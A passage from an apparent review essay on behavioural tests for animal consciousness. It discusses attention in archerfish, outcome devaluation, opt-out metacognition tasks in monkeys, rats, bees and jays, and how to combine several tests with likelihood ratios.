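One experiment he cites looked for *pop-out*, in which an odd item takes no longer to find when more items surround it. Four archerfish saw moving bars, one of which moved twice as fast as the rest, and earned food for hitting any bar. With four, six and eight ordinary bars on the screen, they hit the fast one 68%, 57% and 59% of the time, compared with the 20%, 14% and 11% expected by chance. Extra bars didn't reliably slow them down, as each added bar changed the four fish's typical reaction times by between −50 and +30 milliseconds, and none of these changes differed significantly from zero.

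Three fish slowed down by 90 to 310 milliseconds for each added bar when the target differed only in width. *Parallel Mechanisms for Visual Search in Zebrafish* found that zebrafish took no longer to find a coloured target when there were more distractors. People show both patterns. In *The effect of mood state on visual search times*, each extra item added about 57 milliseconds to a slow search and about 9 to a pop-out search.

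Pop-out alone is weak evidence of attention, because a simple mechanism that compares each bar with its neighbours could find the odd one. Archerfish seem to have such a mechanism. Of 65 neurons recorded in the optic tectum, their main visual area, 41 responded more strongly to a bar that moved differently from its surroundings. The slower searches may be better evidence, since they suggest the fish had to check the bars one at a time.

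Gabay, Leibovich and colleagues (2013), in *Inhibition of return in the archer fish*, tested whether a flash draws a fish's attention. A red box appeared for 100 milliseconds on the left or right, followed by a target that was equally likely to be on either side. In people, the early advantage at the place of a flash gives way to a slowing called *inhibition of return*, which may stop an animal from searching the same spot twice. The experiment gave these results for targets on the side of the flash:

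| Time from flash to target | Three archerfish | Ten people |
|---|---|---|
| 200 milliseconds | One fish was faster. | Faster |
| 700 milliseconds | The other two fish were faster. | Slower |
| 1,300 milliseconds | All three fish were slower. | No difference |

The fish and the people showed the two effects in the same order, but the fish were slower to switch from the first to the second. Each fish responded on at least 230 trials, so the pattern is fairly secure for these three animals. Whether the pattern shows selective attention is less clear. Gabay and colleagues mention a proposal that both effects come from neurons responding less to repeated stimulation, which could happen in many parts of the brain. If so, a fish might show both effects without selecting anything for deeper processing.

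Saban, Sekely and colleagues (2018), in *Endogenous orienting in the archer fish*, made the task harder. They showed a red or green box in the middle, and its colour correctly indicated the target's side on 80% of trials. The box's position gave no clue, so the three fish had to learn what the colours meant. All three were faster on the indicated side when the target came 200 milliseconds later, but slower there when it came after 800 milliseconds.

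Psychologists often take the use of such a cue as a sign of voluntary attention. But Saban and colleagues suggest that the fish may have learned to turn one way for red and the other way for green. *If not When, then Where?* points out that central symbols can trigger reflexive shifts of attention in people too, once they know the symbols' meanings very well. The slower responses at 800 milliseconds also fit the simpler explanation, because in people inhibition of return usually follows reflexive shifts. It would help to swap the meanings of the colours and see how quickly the fish adapt. In Birch's arrowhead example, people adapted quickly to such a swap only if they consciously saw the cues.

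Even if archerfish have selective attention, many other animals may have it too. Lev-Ari, Zahar and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral and neuronal study of inhibition of return in barn owls*, note that inhibition of return appears very early in life and seems to depend on the midbrain, which suggests that all vertebrates might have it. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* traces attention to the last common ancestor of the animals in its title. Someone who thinks spiders and bees are not conscious would then have to accept that attention is common without consciousness, and should learn little about whether a fish is conscious from finding attention in it.

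The fish results also suggest that the theories agree less about attention than they appear to. In people, the global workspace seems to depend on the cortex, but archerfish have no fully developed cortex, and Gabay and colleagues conclude that structures below the cortex are sufficient for inhibition of return. A global workspace theorist can therefore say that the fish have something simpler than the attention the theory requires. Someone who follows Merker will give the same finding much more weight.

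### Attention without awareness

In humans, researchers can check whether attention ever occurs without awareness. In *Attention without awareness in blindsight* (1999), Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz count someone as attending to a place if information about where a stimulus will appear makes them detect it faster or more accurately. The same team later cued the blindsight patient GY to the location of a stimulus he was not aware of (*Spatial attention speeds discrimination without awareness in blindsight*, 2004). The cue helped him judge the stimulus's orientation faster, with no loss of accuracy. The team concluded that attention cannot be sufficient for awareness.

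This assumes that GY had no experience of the stimulus. *Debate on Unconscious Perception* raises the question of how anyone can be sure that a person who doesn't report awareness has none at all. Phillips has the same doubt about blindsight.

Fuentes and Valle-Inclán (2026), in *Reflexive attention can be driven by monocular cues*, looked for a similar effect in 48 people with normal vision. Mirrors let the experimenters show an image to only one eye. A small square flashed to one eye, and then the letter H appeared to the same eye or the other. Both seemed to be in the middle of the view, so the participants couldn't tell which eye had received them. When the H came 100 milliseconds after the square, participants responded 7 to 13 milliseconds faster if both had gone to the same eye. There was no inhibition of return at longer delays.

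The participants saw the square, though, and were unaware only of which eye it had reached. The experiment therefore shows that information people can't report may affect how fast they respond, but not that they attended to something they couldn't see. The check on awareness is also a little puzzling, because nobody scored above 55% when guessing the eye on 60 trials, and by chance about nine of the 48 participants should have. The experiments that Fuentes and Valle-Inclán cite with cues below the threshold of awareness bear more directly on the question.

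Dung accepts that attention is not sufficient for consciousness, but he quotes Graziano and colleagues' reply that people are normally aware of what they attend to, except in a narrow range where a stimulus is strong enough to attract attention but too weak to reach awareness. To produce such a stimulus, they say, experimenters usually have to mask it or make it faint. Dung adds that attention and consciousness have a lot in common. For instance, both select a little information from a great deal and influence decisions.

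The reply works fairly well for healthy people in a laboratory, but less well for GY. The stimuli he fails to report don't have to be especially faint, since experimenters had to weaken the stimuli on his good side to match the two sides.

The larger problem is that the reply only covers how often attention and awareness separate in a conscious species. If some fish have attention but no consciousness, their attention always occurs without awareness, however strong the stimulus. We can't learn from human experiments how many such species there are. The experiments suggest that attention and awareness are closely linked in the human brain, which makes attention better evidence of consciousness in a monkey, whose brain is more like ours, than in an archerfish.

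A test for attention would be more informative if it were also one that people seem to need consciousness to pass. Dung knows of no experiment that tests for selective attention and also satisfies the three desiderata based on human behaviour. A proposal by Droege and colleagues comes close. In Clark and Squire's trace-conditioning experiments, volunteers watched a silent film, and Droege and colleagues think that the unaware volunteers failed to learn because they were concentrating on the film. They predict that only animals able to focus on a task will show this failure. An experimenter could teach animals to link a tone with a puff of air that follows after a gap, and then see whether an absorbing task prevents other animals of the same species from learning the link. The experimenter would also have to check that the task didn't merely stop them from blinking or hearing the tone.

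### Goal-directed action and habit

One of Dung's examples of information integration is *goal-directed action*, which the philosopher Patrick Butlin considers an especially good indicator of consciousness. A goal-directed animal combines what it knows about an action's outcome with how much it currently wants that outcome. A *habit* attaches value to the action itself, so the animal repeats what has brought rewards before. For example, someone might flick a light switch out of habit during a power cut.

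The two look the same until the outcome loses its value. Experimenters can therefore tell them apart by *outcome devaluation*, as in this example:

1. A hungry rat learns that the left lever delivers food pellets and the right lever delivers sugar water.
2. Away from the levers, the experimenter lets the rat eat pellets until it no longer wants them.
3. The rat returns to the levers, which now deliver nothing.

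A goal-directed rat should prefer the right lever from the start, while a rat acting from habit should press both levers about as much as before. The levers must be empty in the last step, because otherwise the rat could press the left one, get an unwanted pellet and gradually learn to press it less. With empty levers, a rat that prefers the right one must have combined two things it learned separately: that the left lever gives pellets and that the rat has had enough pellets.

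Butlin connects this with consciousness because goal-directed action makes information more widely available to the mechanisms that choose what to do. That resembles the broadcast in global workspace theory, but on a much smaller scale. A short computer program could pass the lever test with one list of what each lever delivers and another of how much each food is worth. Passing the test would be better evidence of *widespread* integration if the same animal could also adjust its choices when it was thirsty instead of full, or when it had learned about the food through a different sense.

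Dung also cites no human experiments that show whether people need consciousness for goal-directed action, so this test does not yet have the support that desideratum 1b would give it. Researchers could test this by showing volunteers a picture that indicates which of two rewards has lost its value, and masking the picture on half the trials. If the volunteers changed their choices only when they saw the picture, the rat's success would be better evidence of consciousness.

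### Places and senses

In *conditioned place avoidance*, an animal learns to avoid a place where something harmful happened to it. Researchers have found this in fish, and Dung counts it as evidence of integration because the animal has to connect the harm with its memory of the place. Researchers also test for pain by studying how animals trade off food against electric shocks, and this test is appealing for a similar reason.

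Place avoidance seems to require more than a severed spinal cord can learn, because the cord receives no information about where the animal is. But a fish that was shocked beside a black wall might only have learned to turn away from black. To rule this out, an experimenter could make all the walls the same colour and release the fish from a different side each time. If the fish still avoided the area where it was shocked, it would have to be working out its location from several cues rather than relying on a single learned association.

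Dung mentions another possible sign of integration, *cross-modal learning*, which links information from different senses. For example, an animal might learn by touch in the dark that food is under a cube and not a ball, and then choose the cube by sight alone. It has never seen the cube together with food, so it must have connected how the cube feels with how it looks. Droege and colleagues suggest that if fish combine their senses, the front part of the fish brain may do some of the integrating that the cortex does in mammals. That would weaken Key's argument against consciousness in fish.

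### Integration without awareness

People integrate some information without awareness. A hidden digit can speed up a key press only if the brain connects it with the task instructions. Fuentes and Valle-Inclán describe a more demanding example, in which Rosenthal and others used mirrors to hide the layout of a sequence from volunteers. The volunteers still learned the sequence, even though it was "higher-order", meaning that the next position depends on more than the current one. Their brains must have combined several successive events without their knowing the sequence's layout.

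If people can do this unconsciously, an animal that learns a complicated sequence gives us little reason to think it is conscious. But the volunteers were awake and responding to stimuli they could see, so the result doesn't show that a wholly unconscious brain could do the same. It also doesn't show that every kind of integration can be unconscious. In the human version of the star task, people who already knew the rule could apply it to a star they saw but not to one they didn't report seeing. So people may be able to pick up regularities without awareness, but may need awareness to apply a rule to what is in front of them.

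If that is right, desideratum 2b should give more weight to integration that lets an animal respond sensibly to a new combination of facts. Outcome devaluation comes closer to testing this than sequence learning does, because the rat has to change its choice before experiencing the new situation. Place avoidance does too, if the animal can recognise the place from an unfamiliar direction.

### What anatomy can add

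We can learn little from behaviour about whether signals loop back within a brain, or about how much Φ it has. Someone who holds recurrent processing theory or integrated information theory will also want to know how the brain is connected. Dung cites two 2020 studies indicating that bird brains allow more integration than people had often thought. This makes it harder to dismiss clever behaviour in birds on the grounds that their brains are organised differently from ours.

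Long-distance connections in a bird's brain show only that it could bring information together. Researchers need behavioural tests to find out what information the bird actually combines and whether it can use the result in a new way. A crow that passed a devaluation test would be a stronger candidate for consciousness than a computer program that passed the same test, because the crow also has a brain that could integrate information on a much larger scale.

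## Does monitoring one's own uncertainty indicate consciousness?

When people consciously see something, they normally also know that they see it. Dung takes this as one reason to expect metacognition and consciousness to go together in other animals, and bases desideratum 2c on that expectation. Another reason is that, according to higher-order theories, consciousness requires some form of metacognition.

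Researchers can't ask an animal whether it knows that it sees something, so they test whether it can tell when it is likely to make a mistake. This is a slightly different ability. Someone can see two shades of blue clearly and still be unsure which is darker. An animal that recognises its own uncertainty therefore monitors something about its own processing, but it doesn't necessarily recognise that it is having an experience.

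### Thoughts and feelings of doubt

*Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) distinguishes two forms of metacognition. Declarative metacognition consists of explicit thoughts about one's own mind, such as "I have forgotten her name", and requires a concept of knowing or remembering. Procedural metacognition consists of feelings such as confidence or doubt, which can guide behaviour without any such thought. For example, an actor who hesitates over a line may glance at the script without thinking about his memory. *Chimpanzees show subtle signs of uncertainty when choices are more difficult* describes procedural metacognition as following simple rules, such as looking for more information when something is hard to remember, without explicitly representing them.

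Tests without language can show procedural metacognition at most. Whether that is enough for consciousness depends on the theory one holds.

### The opt-out task

In the most common test, an animal can decline a question for a small but certain reward. A version for monkeys might work like this:

1. The monkey sees a picture, which then disappears for a short or a long delay.
2. On most trials, two symbols appear after the delay. Touching one starts a memory test, and touching the other declines it.
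3. On the remaining trials only the first symbol appears, so the monkey has to take the test.
4. In the test, the monkey chooses between the earlier picture and a different one.

Suppose a correct choice earns 10 drops of juice, a wrong one earns nothing, and declining earns 6. The monkey then gains by taking the test only when it is more than 60% likely to be right. Suppose also that after a long delay it remembers half the pictures and has to guess on the rest, so that it gets 75% of forced tests right. These invented figures give the following results for long delays:

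| What the monkey does | Accuracy on the tests it takes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Takes every test | 75% | 7.5 drops |
| Declines half the tests at random | 75% | 6.75 drops |
| Declines whenever it has forgotten | 100% | 8 drops |
| Declines every test | None taken | 6 drops |

To provide evidence of metacognition, the monkey should decline hard tests more often than easy ones, and it should be more accurate on tests it chooses to take than on tests it is forced to take.

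Experimenters have to compare accuracy on chosen and forced tests of the same difficulty. Suppose half of all delays are short, and the monkey gets 95% of tests right after a short delay and 75% after a long one. If it took every short-delay test and declined every long-delay one, it would get 95% of chosen tests right but only 85% of forced ones. It could produce both results just by learning to avoid long delays, without checking its memory.

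An animal may also opt out often just because it is cautious. In *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?*, Watson (2024) therefore treats bias and metacognition as separate traits in a model of how opting out could evolve.

### Monkeys, rats, bees and jays

Robert Hampton published the best-known version in 2001. Two rhesus monkeys could decline the test on two-thirds of the trials, but had to choose before they saw it. According to Times Higher Education, a monkey earned a small reward for declining, its favourite reward for a correct answer, and nothing for a wrong one. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* reports that after longer delays the monkeys remembered less and declined more often, but stayed accurate when they had been free to decline.

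Nate Kornell and others let monkeys bet on their answers in a memory test. A monkey saw six pictures, then had to find one of them among nine. After answering, but before learning whether it was right, it touched one of two symbols. The risky symbol gave a large reward for a correct answer and nothing for an error, while the safe one gave a small reward either way. The monkeys chose the risky symbol more often when they had answered correctly.

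In *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys* (2025), six monkeys judged their memory accurately both before the test appeared and while it was on the screen. The earlier judgments are more informative, because the monkeys couldn't yet use the familiarity of the pictures in the test.

In Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal's 2007 experiment, rats judged whether a noise was short or long, and could sometimes decline to answer. They tended to decline when the noise was close to the boundary between short and long, and they did worse on those noises when they had to answer than when they chose to. Hampton (2019), in *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight*, considers the evidence for metacognition comparatively strong in rats and relatively weak in pigeons and dogs.

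In *Honey bees selectively avoid difficult choices*, Perry and Barron (2013) tested bees that had learned to choose a target by its position relative to a reference mark. One position offered sugar and the other bitter quinine. According to Discover, the targets overlapped with the mark on hard trials and were centred on it on impossible trials, which had no right answer. The bees could sometimes leave without choosing. Perry explains in Live Science's *What Bees Don't Know Can Help Them* that they left more often when the choice was difficult, and were right more often when they could leave than when they had to choose.

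The bees' improvement in accuracy would be stronger evidence if it appeared among trials of equal difficulty. If the bees left whenever the targets overlapped the mark, they would raise their average accuracy just by skipping the hard trials.

An experiment on birds lacks the comparison. In *Uncertainty monitoring in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)*, Loconsole, Schnell and colleagues (2025) hid a jay's favourite food under one of two red cups, then swapped the cups either once (easy trials) or three to four times (hard trials). The jay could then lift one red cup or a blue cup that always covered its second-favourite food. Seven jays completed 88 trials each. Three of them chose the blue cup on 71–75% of hard trials and 7–38% of easy ones. When these three chose a red cup on a hard trial, they found the favourite food at least 80% of the time.

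Loconsole and colleagues argue that birds reacting only to the amount of shuffling would have done no better than chance when choosing between the red cups. But the three birds might have been better than the others at following the cups and avoided long shuffles for some other reason. Forced trials would have shown whether they did worse when they couldn't decline. Also, two of the three chose a red cup on only about a dozen hard trials, so their accuracy is uncertain.

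### Could associative learning explain it?

Le Pelley argues that simple associative learning can produce the same results. Suppose a rat earns 10 pellets for correctly classifying a noise as short or long, nothing for an error and 6 for declining to answer. For a noise of medium length, either answer is right about half the time and so earns 5 pellets on average, less than declining. After enough trials, the rat will learn to decline when it hears a medium noise, just as it learned one response for short noises and another for long ones. It can learn this from the noises and rewards alone, without monitoring its own uncertainty.

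The same explanation could apply to the bees, since they could learn that overlapping targets often lead to quinine. Perry accepts that an associative model might explain the results equally well (*What bees don't know can help them*, The Conversation).

This explanation is weaker if an animal that opts out of hard trials in one task also does so in a new one. In an earlier report, *Honey bees avoiding decisions*, Perry and Barron (2012) found that four of the ten bees still in the experiment did this. But a bee has to learn the new task first, and in doing so it could also learn which displays are poorly rewarded. Transfer is more convincing if the animal declines the hard trials from the start.

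Subias and colleagues describe other controls that researchers have used with monkeys:

- Monkeys received their rewards and penalties only after several trials, which made it harder to associate a particular picture with a poor result.
- Experimenters disrupted a monkey's memory with magnetic pulses to the brain. The monkey still used the decline response appropriately, although nothing on the screen indicated which memories were poor.
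- Capuchin monkeys readily learned a response for "intermediate" pictures but rarely used one for "uncertain". This suggests that macaques, which do use it, aren't treating it as one more category.

Alexandra Rosati and Laurie Santos tested 120 free-ranging rhesus monkeys without training them, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Do Monkeys Know When They Don’t Know Something?* They put food into one of two cylinders arranged in a V, a problem the monkeys had not seen before. Monkeys that had not seen where the food went were more likely to look into both cylinders before choosing. This is strong evidence against the explanation that rewards during the experiment taught them to look, though they may have learned earlier in life to look around when they can't find food.

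Another possibility, *response competition*, arises when the test and the option to decline appear together. A monkey that remembers the picture reaches for it at once. A monkey that has forgotten feels no strong pull towards any picture, and may touch the decline symbol by default. Hampton ruled this out by making the monkey choose whether to decline before the test appeared. Having the monkey bet after it answers also rules this out.

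These controls make it unlikely that macaques rely only on what they can see or hear. A monkey could still have learned that a faint memory usually leads to a poor reward. Hampton calls such a signal private, because only the animal can detect it, and he counts responses to private signals as introspective. On this view, learning by association and monitoring one's mind are compatible. People presumably also learn from experience that a feeling of doubt often precedes a mistake. Associative learning is a serious rival explanation for the behavior of the bees, whose task contained a visible cue to its difficulty, but a much weaker one for that of monkeys that judge their memory before the test appears.

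### Could an estimate of risk explain it?

Carruthers and Williams offer an explanation that these controls do not rule out. They think the animal estimates the risk and prefers the safe option when the risk is high. It might also feel anxious and act on that. Such an estimate is *first-order*, meaning that it is about the world ("this choice will probably go badly") and not about the animal's own mind ("I don't remember the picture").

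A monkey could make this estimate before the test appears, and in a new task. Declining the test after magnetic pulses also fits the account, since a weaker memory would give the monkey less reason to expect a reward. A letter-sorting machine could work in a similar way, setting aside any envelope whose postcode it can't identify with enough certainty.

More relevant evidence comes from experiments in which a change affects confidence more than accuracy. Stephen Ferrigno and others found that monkeys were more confident with high-contrast pictures than with low-contrast ones, although contrast did not affect their accuracy. In other experiments, temporarily disrupting part of the prefrontal cortex made monkeys' confidence judgements worse but left their answers as accurate as before. A demanding second task also harms monkeys' judgements about their answers more than the answers themselves.

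So the monkeys' confidence is not just the strength of the signal that produced the answer, and a partly separate process must assess the answer. Carruthers and Williams can accept this, because the process that estimates risk could be separate from the one that chooses a picture, and high contrast could wrongly lower its risk estimate. Subias and colleagues trace the difficulty to Josef Perner's distinction between being in a state and knowing that one is in it. The experiments show that macaques respond to something about their own processing, but they don't show that macaques represent it as their own.

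### Metacognition without awareness

If people could judge their accuracy only for stimuli they consciously perceived, the opt-out task would also satisfy desideratum 1b. One way to test this is to let people bet on their answers and check whether they bet high more often when they are right than when they are wrong, which is called *metacognitive sensitivity*. Someone who bets high on 80% of right guesses and 50% of wrong ones has it, while someone who bets high on 70% of both is confident but can't tell right guesses from wrong ones.

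In 2013, Lucie Charles and others tested whether people with normal vision can recognise their own errors without consciously seeing what they are responding to. Volunteers responded to a masked digit, then indicated whether they had seen it and whether they had made an error. Even when they reported not seeing the digit, they recognised their errors more often than expected by chance. However, an electrical brain response that normally follows an error appeared only when they had seen the digit. The team proposed that people evaluate individual responses consciously, but can also estimate the probability of an error unconsciously.

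If that is right, an animal might pass an opt-out test using the unconscious estimate alone. Phillips's objection to blindsight also applies here. If the volunteers had faint glimpses of the digit, their results would not undermine the link between metacognition and consciousness.

Results also depend on how confidence is measured. Hampton cites evidence that some tasks look implicit when people rate their confidence on a continuous scale but explicit when they choose between two levels. Nearly all animal experiments offer only two options, so they may detect kinds of monitoring that other measures would miss.

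Monkeys can locate a masked target after reporting that nothing appeared, an ability that resembles blindsight. Hampton suggests testing whether they can monitor this ability. An experimenter could let them decline to choose a location, and compare reported with unreported targets at the same accuracy. If the monkeys declined when they were likely to be wrong, but only for reported targets, the opt-out task would look like a better guide to awareness. If they did this equally well for both kinds of target, passing the task would be weaker evidence of awareness.

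### What a pass adds under each theory

Suppose a monkey passes a well-controlled opt-out test, and an observer was 30% confident beforehand that monkeys are conscious. The likelihood ratios below are invented, but they illustrate how much the observer's theory matters:

| Theory | Why a pass matters, or doesn't | Likelihood ratio | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-order, with simple monitoring enough | Procedural metacognition may be the kind of representation the theory requires. | 10 | 81% |
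| Global workspace | A memory that the monkey can both use and assess is probably available to several systems. | 4 | 63% |
| Attention schema | The monkey monitors its memory, which is only indirect evidence that it has a model of its attention. | 2 | 46% |
| Recurrent processing, integrated information or midbrain | Consciousness doesn't depend on metacognition. | 1.2 | 34% |
| Higher-order, with explicit thoughts required | The monkey may have no thoughts about its own mind. | 1.1 | 32% |

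Higher-order theorists appear at both ends of the table. According to Paul and colleagues, Carruthers accepts that, on his demanding version of the theory, most animals are probably not conscious. He would be very impressed by clear evidence that a monkey thinks about its own mind, but he doubts that opting out provides it.

Supporters of the less demanding versions can also cite evidence from the brain. Some of them associate human awareness with activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, partly because this activity differs between conscious and unconscious perception even when performance is equal. Disrupting the same region in monkeys impaired their confidence but not their accuracy. This parallel makes it more plausible that monkeys monitor their perceptions as people do, although Paul and colleagues note that researchers still dispute what the human activity means.

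An animal's failure on a test of metacognition could reflect the task rather than a lack of metacognition, so it isn't decisive evidence against consciousness, even if metacognition is necessary for it. Capuchins often don't use the option to decline a test, perhaps because they tolerate risk well. But in another experiment, they had to go to a separate room to collect any reward for a memory test, and their movements before they learned the result suggested that they could tell when they had answered correctly.

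## What do several tests show that one cannot?

A conscious animal can fail a test, or a non-conscious one can pass it, for reasons specific to that test. For example, a researcher who judged capuchins only by how often they decline memory tests would underrate them. Such misleading results are easier to notice when the same species takes several tests. Under desideratum 3b, researchers also check whether the results correlate.

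Dung reasons that if consciousness enables several abilities, an animal that has one of them probably has the others. He therefore expects that species that pass one test will tend to pass the rest. Within a species, all the abilities should work on a stimulus that the animal consciously perceives, and many should fail when the stimulus is subliminal.

A correlation between poor tests proves little. For example, two tests that any animal with good eyesight can pass will agree closely. Dung therefore uses 3b only to strengthen tests that already satisfy other desiderata.

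### Birch's search for a cluster

Birch starts from what he calls the *facilitation hypothesis*, which is that consciously perceiving a stimulus helps with a cluster of abilities, compared with perceiving it unconsciously. He thinks supporters of all the popular theories of consciousness can accept this, even if they disagree about which abilities belong in the cluster. The hypothesis conflicts with the view that conscious perception makes no difference to cognition, and with the view that it affects only what people can report. Birch answers the second view with human evidence on three other abilities: trace conditioning, rapid reversal learning and cross-modal learning.

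The evidence on cross-modal learning is the least settled. In the McGurk effect, seeing a speaker's lips changes the speech sound people hear. Palmer and Ramsey hid the lips with flash suppression, and the effect vanished. Scott and others later reported that people could learn to associate pictures with spoken names when both were subliminal. Birch replies that they excluded volunteers who heard a name, but may not have excluded those who consciously heard a sound without recognising it as a name. The McGurk evidence supports the claim about learning only indirectly, because the effect is a change in perception rather than learning.

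Birch's programme has four steps:

1. Find out which abilities conscious perception facilitates in humans.
2. Look for the same abilities in another species.
3. Mask the stimuli, and check whether these abilities fail together while simpler ones survive.
4. Compare many species, to see whether the abilities also come and go together in evolution.

The third step is there because a critic could accept that bees have all three abilities and still say that each depends on its own unconscious mechanism. If one mask disables all three abilities, they probably depend on something in common.

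The third step also helps researchers judge whether a mask worked, since a bee cannot report what it saw. If the mask disrupts only trace conditioning, it may just make that task harder. If it also disrupts reversal learning and cross-modal learning but leaves simpler learning intact, Birch takes this as evidence both that the mask hid the stimulus from consciousness and that the three abilities depend on consciousness. That is reasonable, but both conclusions rest on the same data, which could also be explained by the mask disrupting some other process that all three abilities need. Birch suggests delay conditioning as the simpler ability for comparison, but experiments have given conflicting results on whether people need awareness for it. A safer choice might be the tendency of a brief flash to attract attention, which survives masking in people.

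| Finding in the new species | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The whole cluster is present and fails together under masking. | This is strong evidence of consciousness, and stronger still if the abilities also evolve together. |
| The abilities are present, but the mask disrupts only some of them. | They may have separate mechanisms. |
| Only one or two of the abilities are present. | The evidence is weak, as when a patient has one or two symptoms of a disease. |
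| None of the abilities is present. | This is slight evidence against consciousness. |

Dung says that not finding the cluster in a species wouldn't count significantly against consciousness. Like any failed test, it must count a little, but the evidence is weak because consciousness might help other species with different things. Dung points out that the method works best if the function of consciousness stayed much the same over long periods of evolution. Finding the cluster in distantly related species would support that assumption.

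Birch's own review of bees in 2020 shows how incomplete the evidence can be. Honey bees learned that an odour predicted sugar about five seconds later, but nobody showed that they had learned the length of the gap, and some of the odour may have lingered. Bumblebees did learn lengths of time. After a first drop of sugar, they waited longer before trying for a second when the interval was 36 seconds than when it was 12 or 6. However, the first drop was a reward, so this wasn't trace conditioning. Both kinds of bee quickly learn when one colour stops predicting nectar and another starts to. Bumblebees that had found food at a cross-shaped pattern of scent later preferred cross-shaped patterns they could see.

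These results come from different species, and honey bees and bumblebees don't always perform alike. When experimenters repeatedly reverse a rule, bumblebees seem to improve, while honey bees seem to get worse. Birch found no evidence on whether masking disrupts any of these abilities in bees, or on whether the abilities correlate across species. He concluded that the case for consciousness in bees was growing but still some way from strong.

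### One threshold for many tasks

Crump and Birch propose lengthening a stimulus in small steps, which gives a more precise prediction. If an animal's performance in the star task suddenly improves when the star is shown for 50 milliseconds, perhaps because the animal begins to perceive it consciously, the same threshold should appear in tests of metacognition, trace conditioning, reversal learning, cross-modal learning and the interpretation of three-dimensional scenes.

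The two columns of invented results below show what the experimenter would be looking for:

| Task | Shared threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Star task | 50 milliseconds | 30 milliseconds |
| Reversal learning | 50 milliseconds | 60 milliseconds |
| Trace conditioning | 50 milliseconds | 80 milliseconds |
| Cross-modal learning | 50 milliseconds | 110 milliseconds |

If longer stimuli helped only because they were stronger signals, the thresholds would be more likely to differ between tasks, since some tasks presumably need a stronger signal than others. If each threshold could fall at any of ten equally likely durations, three unrelated tasks would agree by chance one time in 100, and five would agree one time in 10,000. Crump and Birch argue that signal strength becomes a less plausible explanation as more tasks, and more varied ones, share a threshold. They think a shared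 threshold would be convincing even in bees, crabs or octopuses, whose brains are very unlike ours.

That may be too optimistic, because the calculation only rules out coincidence. An animal whose eyes needed 50 milliseconds to form a usable image would show the same threshold in every visual task, whether or not it was conscious. The experimenter also needs a task that the animal can still do below the threshold. If a star shown for 20 milliseconds still attracts the animal's attention, its eyes and at least part of its brain must have registered the star. The step that fails below 50 milliseconds must then come later in processing, although it could be entry into working memory rather than consciousness.

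The tasks also have to use the same stimulus, since a dimmer one would probably need longer to cross any threshold. For the same reason, an experimenter who moved from vision to hearing shouldn't expect to find a 50-millisecond threshold again. They would instead test whether the hearing tasks share a threshold of their own.

### What else could make the results correlate?

Dung acknowledges that his list consists mainly of signs of general cognitive sophistication. General intelligence could therefore explain why some species pass many of the tests and others pass few. It doesn't as easily explain why one animal's abilities fail together under masking, because a monkey is equally intelligent on masked and unmasked trials. For comparisons between species, researchers could add difficult tasks that people can do without awareness, such as learning a sequence whose layout they can't see. If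 the same species do well on these tasks and pass the tests of consciousness, intelligence is probably the better explanation.

*Working memory* is a more serious rival because a mask might keep a stimulus out of it. Trace conditioning would then fail because the animal couldn't hold the signal across the gap, and other tasks would fail for similar reasons. An experimenter could check this by keeping the stimulus easy to see but making it harder to remember, for example by adding a second task during the gap. If that disrupted the same abilities to the same extent as the mask did, working memory could explain the pattern on its own. A global workspace theorist, however, might not regard working memory as a rival to consciousness.

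*Signal strength* predicts that masking will most impair the tasks that need the most information, whether or not people need consciousness for them. The best comparison is therefore between an easy task that people can't do without awareness and a harder one that they can. If masking stopped an animal from doing the easy task but not the harder one, a weakened signal would be a poor explanation.

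*Shared ancestry* affects only comparisons between species. If ten species of monkey passed two tests and ten species of frog failed both, the results of the two tests would correlate perfectly, but the monkeys may all have inherited both abilities from one ancestor. Having fur would correlate just as well with either ability. Birch asks whether lineages that evolve one ability go on to evolve the others quickly and reliably. Five lineages that each evolved both abilities independently would be much better evidence than ten closely related monkey species. Intelligence can also evolve more than once, so this comparison deals with shared ancestry but not with the other rival explanations.

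Brown, Paul and Birch, in *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*, respond to the complaint that animal tests may detect learning, integration or metacognition rather than consciousness itself. They say the same worry applies to tests for patients, such as the perturbational complexity index, which measures the complexity of the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse. The index might track sleep, coma and wakefulness without tracking experience. The parallel is fair, but researchers who work with patients have a check that animal researchers lack. According to Negro and Mudrik, in *Testing for consciousness beyond consensus cases*, the index predicts very well which patients will recover consciousness, and someone who recovers can usually talk.

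### How much do three passes add?

In the following example, a conscious animal passes each of three tests with probability 0.6, and a non-conscious animal passes each with probability 0.2. The likelihood ratio of a single pass is therefore 3. An observer who starts 20% confident that a species is conscious has odds of 1 to 4, and one pass raises these to 3 to 4, or 43%.

The value of the other two passes depends on whether the tests are *independent given consciousness*. This means that among conscious animals, those that pass one test are no more likely than the rest to pass another, and that the same is true among non-conscious animals. The observer can then multiply the ratios:

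3 × 3 × 3 = 27

If a species passes all three tests, the odds that it is conscious become 27 to 4, a probability of about 87%. If 200 out of 1,000 species are conscious, about 43 of them pass all three tests, compared with only about six of the 800 that are not conscious.

At the other extreme, the tests are fully redundant, so any animal that passes one passes all. This could happen if an experimenter ran the same task with three different colours. The second and third passes add no evidence, so the ratio stays at 3 and the observer remains 43% confident.

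| Tests passed | Confidence if the tests are independent | Confidence if they are fully redundant |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 87% | 43% |
| Two | 53% | Can't happen |
| One | 16% | Can't happen |
| None | 3% | 11% |

When tests differ in quality, a mixed result can still favor one conclusion. Bayne and colleagues describe an unresponsive patient who imagines things on command but shows no sign of following a story. They would first ask whether the story test suited this patient, and then whether a false positive on the imagery test is more likely than a false negative on the story test. With invented figures, a conscious patient passes the imagery test with probability 0.5 and an unconscious one with probability 0.02, so a pass is 25 times as likely if the patient is conscious. For the story test the probabilities of passing are 0.4 and 0.05, so a failure is about 0.63 times as likely if the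 patient is conscious. If the tests are independent, someone who was 20% confident beforehand that the patient is conscious should end up about 80% confident.

Most real tests share some of their errors, which can be worse than full redundancy. Suppose that, in the example of the three equal tests, a few non-conscious species are intelligent enough to pass every time. The others pass slightly less often than before, so each test's overall pass rate among non-conscious species is still 0.2.

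| Non-conscious species that always pass | Confidence after three passes |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| 2% | 67% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 10% | 35% |

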